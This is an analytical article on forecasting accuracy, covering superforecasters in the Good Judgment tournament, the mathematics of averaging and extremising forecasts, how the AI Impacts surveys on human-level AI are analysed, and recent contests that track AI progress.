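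The word "superforecaster" marks a cut-off, the top 2% of forecasters, rather than a distinct kind of person. The online post *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* observes that there will always be a top 2%. There is no evidence of a gap between them and the people just below.

Among the 743 participants, accuracy correlated most strongly with how often people updated their forecasts, at 0.49. The correlation was 0.30 for both working in a team and taking longer over each question, 0.23 for scores on a test of abstract reasoning, about 0.2 for knowledge of current affairs, and 0.17 for training. Subject knowledge therefore helped, but less than regular attention did. All the participants knew a lot about politics, though, which probably made the correlation with knowledge smaller than it would be in the general public.

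The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs was important in Tetlock's earlier study, but in the tournament, forecasters' answers about which they were more like did not significantly predict their accuracy. They answered only one question about this, though, whereas Tetlock had used a whole questionnaire. A broader measure of open-mindedness did predict accuracy, but only weakly.

### How a superforecaster works

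The project taught forecasters to start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), adjust for whatever is unusual about the case, and keep updating as news comes in or time passes. Most updates should be small, but occasionally the evidence justifies a large one.

In September 2011, for example, IARPA asked whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such events had happened in roughly 20% of four-month periods. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates week by week as nothing happened. If the chance is 20% over four months and nothing happens in the first two, the same underlying rate gives a chance of about 11% for the last two.

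On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored a very poor 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their reasoning wasn't obviously wrong, since events with an 11% chance sometimes happen.

Kokotajlo describes some evidence for starting with base rates. The project asked trained forecasters to note which principles from their training they had used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past events, had a significant positive link to accuracy. The forecasters were reporting on their own reasoning, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

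The benefit of updating is clearer. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, so they evidently did better because they revised their forecasts rather than because they started with better ones. Failing to revise hurt the accuracy of confident forecasters. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

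Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than most people do. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made the forecasts significantly less accurate. A survey that offers only "likely" and "unlikely" will lose some of what its respondents know.

### Why the average beats the average forecaster

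Combining many forecasts into one is called aggregation, and the simplest way to do it is to take the average. The following equation is always true, whatever the forecasts and the outcome:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average, so it measures how much people disagree. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The forecasts are 0.2, 0 and 0.2 away from their average of 0.7, so the variance is 0.027. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.09, which equals the squared error of the average forecast, (1 − 0.7)².

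The equation follows from writing each person's error as the error of the group average plus that person's distance from the average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The distances from the average add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the squared errors are averaged over the group, leaving the squared error of the group average plus the variance.

The average forecast can therefore never score worse than the typical member of the group. It can easily score worse than the best member, as in the example, where the person who said 0.9 did much better than the average. But the best person on one question is often not the best on the next, and the average benefits from this over time. Suppose one forecaster gives two events 0.9 and 0.5, another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.13. The average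 forecast is 0.7 both times and has a mean squared error of 0.09, so it beats both people overall even though one of them beat it on each question.

The equation also explains why averaging helped Tetlock's hedgehogs so much. Their forecasts were far apart, so the variance was large. If everyone gives the same probability, the variance is zero and the average of a thousand forecasts is no better than any one of them.

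This is an argument for keeping forecasters apart, since people who talk to each other may make the same mistakes. But working together also lets them exchange information and criticize each other's reasoning, and the tournament tested which effect was larger. Individual team members were more accurate than people working alone. Discussion could improve each person's forecast while reducing the benefit of averaging, but the teams' combined forecasts also did well. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's summary that ordinary teams beat the "wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%, prediction markets (in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens) beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat those markets by 15% to 30%.

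The project taught team members to question each other and share evidence, and the teams competed with one another. Researchers who only attend the same conferences may influence each other without doing any of this, so the teams' success doesn't guarantee that discussion improves forecasts.

### Weighting by track record

A simple average gives the worst forecaster as much weight as the best. Good Judgment's winning method gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort, and less weight to old forecasts. If the person who said 0.9 in the example has the best record and gets double weight, the combined forecast rises from 0.7 to 0.75 and the squared error falls from 0.09 to about 0.06.

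Weighting forecasters by their track records works only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. In the tournament, the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 was high enough to make weighting worthwhile. With only a few resolved questions per person, the weights would mostly reflect luck and could make the combined forecast worse.

### Extremising

The project's last step was extremising, which means moving the combined probability away from 50%. A common formula turns the combined probability p into:

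p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With an exponent of a = 2.5, a probability of 70% becomes 89%, and 30% becomes 11%. With a = 1, the forecast doesn't change, and values below 1 move it towards 50%. Good Judgment estimated the exponent from its data. It combined the forecasts using their odds, p / (1 − p), as Mellers and colleagues (2019) describe.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than the individual forecasts behind it, because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose three forecasters all begin at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that supports the event. Each clue alone justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and arrive at about 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, because each forecaster has seen only one clue. Extremising the average to 89% brings it much closer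 to 93% and reduces the expected squared error from 0.12 to 0.07.

If all three forecasters had read the same news report, they would have only one clue between them, and 70% would be the correct forecast. Extremising to 89% would then raise the expected squared error from 0.21 to about 0.25, about the same as always forecasting 50%. In this simple case, the right exponent is the number of independent clues, which is 3 if each forecaster has a different clue and 1 if they all have the same one. Nobody can tell which case applies from the forecasts alone, because all three are 70% either way.

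The formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the right starting point isn't 50%. Suppose the base rate is 10% and three people each raise their estimate to 30% because of a different independent clue. Together, the three clues justify a forecast of about 86%. But 30% is below 50%, so extremising with a = 2.5 lowers the forecast to 11%. For an event with no precedent, such as the arrival of AGI, people don't agree on the starting point.

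Good Judgment could check its exponent against the outcomes of hundreds of questions. Its full method beat a control group's simple average by as much as 60%, though part of that gain came from having better forecasters. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, extremising and other adjustments generally add little for superforecasters. This makes sense if the superforecasters' teams had already shared most of the evidence.

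### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in *The Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Many people have cited this figure as proof that talented amateurs beat experts.

The main evidence is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared Good Judgment's forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 with those of an internal prediction market run by US intelligence agencies, in which analysts with security clearances traded on the likelihood of events. Lower scores are better, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' market at 0.23.

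*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed this and other studies and found that the popular claim goes well beyond the evidence. The winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and thousands of regular volunteers, weighted the forecasters by past accuracy and other traits, and extremised the result. Good Judgment has confirmed that no study compared superforecasters alone with the analysts' market. The following year, a market of superforecasters did about as well as the same method, but that comparison did not include analysts.

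How well the volunteers did against the analysts depended on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts. Leech and Yagudin report that a simple average of those forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' prediction market. The volunteers' own prediction market was about as good as the analysts', and only the best statistical methods were clearly better. Nobody applied those methods to the analysts' forecasts, so a good part of the 34.7% lead may be due to the methods rather than the forecasters. Goldstein and colleagues chose the winning method after seeing the results, which can exaggerate a lead, but they noted that several other Good Judgment methods came within 2% of it.

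It is also unclear how well the market represented expert opinion. Mandel (2019) points out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that its members were a small group of volunteers from the intelligence agencies. They may have been better than average at forecasting, and they got clear feedback on their accuracy. But analysts usually specialize, and the questions covered the whole world. Christian Ruhl, in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, gives the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the ruble. Nobody knows how many of the market's forecasts came from people working in their own field.

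Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with experts. In the one they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might matter more in complex technical fields such as machine learning, but they were only 40% confident of this.

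The tournament gives a reason to be careful with the raw average of an expert survey, though it does not justify ignoring AI researchers and relying on generalists instead. The volunteers' forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' market when averaged, but more accurate after they were weighted and extremised (pushed closer to 0% or 100%). Survey organisers usually lack the track records needed to make either adjustment.

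### Short questions and frequent feedback

People develop skill when their environment is regular enough to learn from and they get many chances to practise. The tournament met both conditions. Participants in the first two years answered an average of 121 questions, and the project recalculated their scores every time a question closed. Intelligence analysts often write forecasts too vague to score, so they learn much less from their mistakes. Researchers who forecast AGI also get little feedback, since they may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

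Most of the questions also concerned events between a month and a year away. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead, but this is little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be ten or twenty years ahead. Kokotajlo, who was looking for lessons about forecasting advanced AI, accepts that the tournament provides no direct evidence on that subject. He still recommends the superforecasters' habits, because people who did well on one kind of political question tended to do well on others, which suggests a fairly general skill.

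Some of those habits are hard to apply to AGI. The tournament's forecasters could usually get a base rate by counting previous elections, missile tests or clashes at sea. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AGI has to decide which past events are similar. Earlier AI methods that stalled suggest a very different rate from long-running computing trends that continued.

### AI systems reach the superforecasters' level

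By mid-2026 AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the two on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the result in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the overall score comes from questions that a computer generates from data such as share prices, and half from questions on forecasting sites and prediction markets. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the second kind, which more often requires judgement about unusual events.

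Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April when superforecasters still led, raised several objections. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The superforecasters also had to answer many questions in little time, without working in teams or updating their forecasts. Some AI systems copied the market's probability when it was in their instructions. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, unlike most of those that Good Judgment's clients ask.

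Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticisms are reasonable. Teamwork and updating were two of the main reasons for the superforecasters' success in the original tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older, and planned to collect new ones in fall 2026.

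## The surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI, 2016 to 2024

The Good Judgment Project could weight its forecasters by accuracy because most of its questions closed within a year. Nobody can do that yet for forecasts of human-level AI. The fullest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, which asked them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 when machines would outperform people at everything. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the last, but changing the wording of the question shifts it by more than those 19 years.

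### Who answers, and what they answer

AI Impacts invites people who recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. The first two rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and answers from the old and new venues were similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team looked for the addresses of about 21,800 authors and found 92% of them. After a small trial showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate, the team offered it to everyone.

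The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the December 2024 round, published in September 2026, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. Removing respondents who had received the invitation by mistake left 1,580, the sample for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts words its main question in two ways. It asks either when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or when they could do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). In both versions, it tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

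| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions. The 2023 results used 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round, probably because of a small change in the analysis.

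### From three answers to one curve

Half the respondents see three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the probability of human-level AI to reach each one. The other half see three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability of human-level AI within each.

Grace and colleagues turn every set of three points into a smooth curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is proportional to

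t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. A computer finds the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three points. The team then averages everyone's curves, one year at a time:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i assigns to HLMI being feasible within t years. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

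The team averages probabilities rather than years because extreme answers would distort an average of years. Some people answer "never", which the 2023 analysis recorded as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculated that the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

An average of probabilities can describe a view that nobody holds. If half of the respondents give HLMI a 95% chance by 2047 and the other half give it 5%, the average is 50%. A reader who hears that "experts see even odds by 2047" will think the respondents are undecided, when they are actually split into two confident groups.

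### What the moving date says about earlier answers

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, and by another five in the 14 months after that. In 2023, respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the new venues don't explain that year's jump. The obvious explanation is the news between the two rounds, which included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

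Forecasts should change when new information arrives, so a change alone doesn't show that the earlier forecast was bad. The change in the headline date also exaggerates how much people changed their minds. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the 2023 curve passes 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It rises slowly after 2047, reaching only about 56% to 60% by 2060, depending on how one interpolates between 2047 and 2110. The 2022 respondents gave 2060 a probability of 50%, so the 13-year change in the headline date corresponds to a change of six to ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2060.

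The direction of the changes is more informative. If a year passes without HLMI or other relevant news, the date by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of HLMI should move later. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and sees a 50% chance within 45 years. After six uneventful years she should still see a 50% chance within 45 years, so her date moves from 2061 to 2067. The respondents' date moved to 2060 instead, which suggests that they found progress encouraging even before ChatGPT.

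People who make full use of what they know can't predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would revise now. Three revisions in the same direction may therefore mean that the respondents were too cautious each time. But three is a small number, and the first revision was tiny. An older poll also weakens the pattern. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention a survey at a 2011 conference in which 35 participants gave a median date of 2050, eleven years earlier than the much larger group that AI Impacts questioned in 2016. The two groups differed, so the comparison is loose, but the median date has not moved earlier with every survey.

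The forecast dates for FAOL were even less steady. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved 28 years later, while the date for HLMI moved slightly earlier. Anything researchers learned about AI in those six years should have moved both in the same direction.

A large sample does little to protect against a mistake of this kind. Grace and colleagues put a narrow band of uncertainty around the average curve, but that band only shows how much the average might differ if they had reached other researchers. If most of the field underestimates language models, surveying a thousand more researchers won't correct the error. The December 2024 answers carry the same risk, and they were already 21 months old at publication. Researchers have since seen two more years of progress, and if they revise their forecasts as they have before, they would now name an earlier date.

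### HLMI against FAOL

Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. The two should arrive at about the same time, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues point to two differences, besides the definitions, that might contribute to the gap. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without a major disruption. Also, before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads them to give a later date for all jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested another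 possible explanation, that respondents expect people to keep AI out of at least one occupation. The instructions exclude that reading, but respondents may not have followed them.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues had a third estimate. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, the area would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median of these extrapolations was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL, so the HLMI answers fit better with what researchers say about progress in their own areas. The same people supplied both numbers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

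### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The second framing effect is harder to explain away, because the event is identical in both versions of the question and only the form of the answer differs. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were consistently more sceptical than those who gave years for fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, so the groups can't have differed much in their prior beliefs.

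These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, as Adamczewski lists them:

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For a 20-year horizon, the typical answer was 50% to one version of the question and 2% to another. If machines can do everything by 2043, the 2% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.96, close to the worst possible, and the 50% forecast will get 0.25. If they can't, the 2% forecast will be almost perfect. AI researchers' predictions therefore have to be scored separately for each version of the question.

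Averaging doesn't remove this error, because the wording pushes everyone who gets the same version in the same direction. AI Impacts combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers in its published dates. This is a sensible compromise, but nobody knows whether the correct date is halfway between the two results.

Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. In 2023, even the version of the question that drew later forecasts gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner, but whether they now expect it in 15 years or 50 depends on how the question is worded.

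### Why a range reports the answers better

Adamczewski argued that the analyst's choices also matter, and tested several of them on the 2023 data. Some made little difference. For example, a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that fit every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

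Replacing the average with the median made a large difference because the median produces a steeper curve, with lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates. If a quarter of respondents think an event will never happen, the average probability can't rise above 75%, however certain the rest are. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the doubters are, so it reaches 100% once more than half of the respondents are certain.

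Adamczewski also pooled the answers on HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight, on the grounds that they concern nearly the same event.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can thus yield a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2110. (Grace and colleagues published 2116 for FAOL, and the small difference comes from the rerun.) Adamczewski recommends dropping the single year and reporting that researchers think full automation unlikely by 2048 (20%) and probable by 2103 (80%). This shows readers how uncertain the typical respondent is, and the two points are more useful than a 50% date for checking accuracy later.

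The respondents disagree more than even that range suggests. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. On FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, near zero and near certainty.

The case for reporting a range is strong, and Adamczewski was very confident of it. The range of 2048 to 2103 is more disputable, since Adamczewski had only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions and very low confidence in using the median. Someone who thinks the FAOL question confuses people would leave it out and report 2031 to 2110, which makes early arrival look much more likely.

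Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for HLMI, the earlier of the survey's two dates, and the seventh gave both.

### How the milestone forecasts fared

HLMI is still in the future, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and the forecast dates for many of those have passed. The 2023 round included 39 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a song that could pass for a Taylor Swift hit, with about 250 estimates for each.

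Two people who compared such forecasts with events in 2023 reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the dates from the 2016 survey with what AI could do by then and judged them "just right" as a group, neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, focused on language models and found that their progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

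Both can be right, because early and late arrivals can offset each other when the forecasts are judged as a set. If five milestones arrive four years before their expected dates and five arrive four years after, the average error is zero, though every forecast was wrong by four years. In probability forecasting terms, the experts could be well calibrated overall and still discriminate poorly, by expecting the wrong things first. Cotra's test also covered much shorter forecasts. A respondent in the summer of 2022 had six more years of evidence than one in 2016, but could still miss what would happen within months.

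Later survey responses are consistent with this. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in the 2023 survey and three had earlier ones, so the 2016 respondents had hardly been too pessimistic about most tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, however, 21 of 32 dates moved earlier, though the average change was only one year, compared with 13 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

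The respondents' clearest error was about the order in which AI would reach milestones. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, and according to VentureBeat they expected it to take 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, in November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

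Scoring the milestones involves a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. A milestone can therefore be met without anyone having built the system, and two careful scorers may disagree about a video game that no laboratory has tried. Scorers can also interpret words like "novice" and "indistinguishable" strictly or generously. Many of the tasks depend on the same advances in language models, so they are not independent tests of the experts' skill.

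*There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, a news report reposted by Jimmys Post, cites AI Impacts' judgement that the 2016 respondents did a "fairly good job" of forecasting milestones. In the same report, Émile Torres, then at Case Western Reserve University, replied that many AI experts have a poor record and that the field could go through another "winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. Recently, though, the experts have mostly erred by expecting progress to be slower than it was. Even a good record on milestones would be limited evidence about dates for HLMI, because a person can foresee which tasks AI will master next year and still have no idea how many more remain before it can do all human work.

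### Who is missing, and Grace's replies

Low response rates are the most common complaint about the surveys. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened a survey about its future. Most such criticism concerns the question about extinction risk, on which the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Low response rates could also skew the forecast dates for HLMI, if people who expect it soon are more likely to take part.

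Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for such a large mailing. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. People who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else, so enthusiasts can't have produced that result. These answers are good for 2023 but somewhat weaker for the newest round, which had a response rate of 10%.

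The response bias that the team could measure probably made the survey's date for HLMI slightly later than a representative sample would have given. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the mailing list.

Grace concedes that experts' predictions change with the wording of the question, and that they differ so much from one another that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She defends the surveys as rough estimates from well-informed people, which are useful because governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway.

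Most respondents had thought little about the question, which also weakens the surveys. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This supports Grace's argument that activists did not dominate the sample. But frequent attention to a question was one of the best signs of accuracy in the Good Judgment tournament, and a researcher who spends 15 minutes on the whole survey can't spend much of that time on HLMI.

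The leading AI companies are thinly represented among the respondents. Their researchers tend to know about unreleased systems, and their heads expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. Inviting more of their staff would probably bring the date forward, but not by much under AI Impacts' method. If 158 company researchers, a tenth of the current sample, joined and all gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2042, the average would rise from 50% to about 54%. They would change the result substantially only if their answers were given more weight than other people's, and without track records the survey provides no basis for choosing that weight.

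## Forecasting contests on AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Forecasts of next year's AI test results can be scored within months, unlike forecasts of human-level AI. Since 2021, AI experts and superforecasters have made such short-term forecasts in several contests, and most participants underestimated the pace of progress.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran one of the first contests, from 2021 to 2023. AI's scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, were in a range the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

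### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

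By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI's results on tests and in competition. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
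| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, the percentages are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many independent questions, because results would land above the forecast's median as often as below it. Both groups' percentages were far below 50%.

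Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI's gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, which are close together and both near the worst possible score of 1. Their logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, are much further apart. The difference of 1.3 is the natural logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1.

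Multiplying the same ratio across all four questions gives about 65 to 1. That would be overwhelming if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved.

### More accurate on AI, but not overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

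The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. Their better results on AI may reflect optimism about technology as much as an understanding of it.

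Educated members of the public were much less accurate than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Still, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

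Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. On the AI tests, most participants erred in the same direction, which combining their forecasts can't correct.

The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so a reader can't use these results to decide between people who fear advanced AI and people who don't.

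One of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom does not affirm it, their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.01. If he does, the experts will have a clearly better logarithmic score, even though they also thought it unlikely.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

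In June 2025 the same institute began asking a fixed panel for forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. For most quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, much longer than AI Impacts' respondents spend on theirs.

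About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The disagreement had little to do with profession, since computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. If the heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than other experts do, there is little sign in the panel's forecasts that people in the industry generally agree with them.

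The panel, known as LEAP, soon underestimated several results. One of its first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best system had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The minority of experts who had expected at least 90% by 2030, about 23%, were closer than the majority.

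In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier systems had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points, so the jump looks larger than it was, but the score still reached the median forecast for 2030 years early.

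Forecasters also misjudged growth in task length. The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026, when the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, LEAP asked what the figure would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

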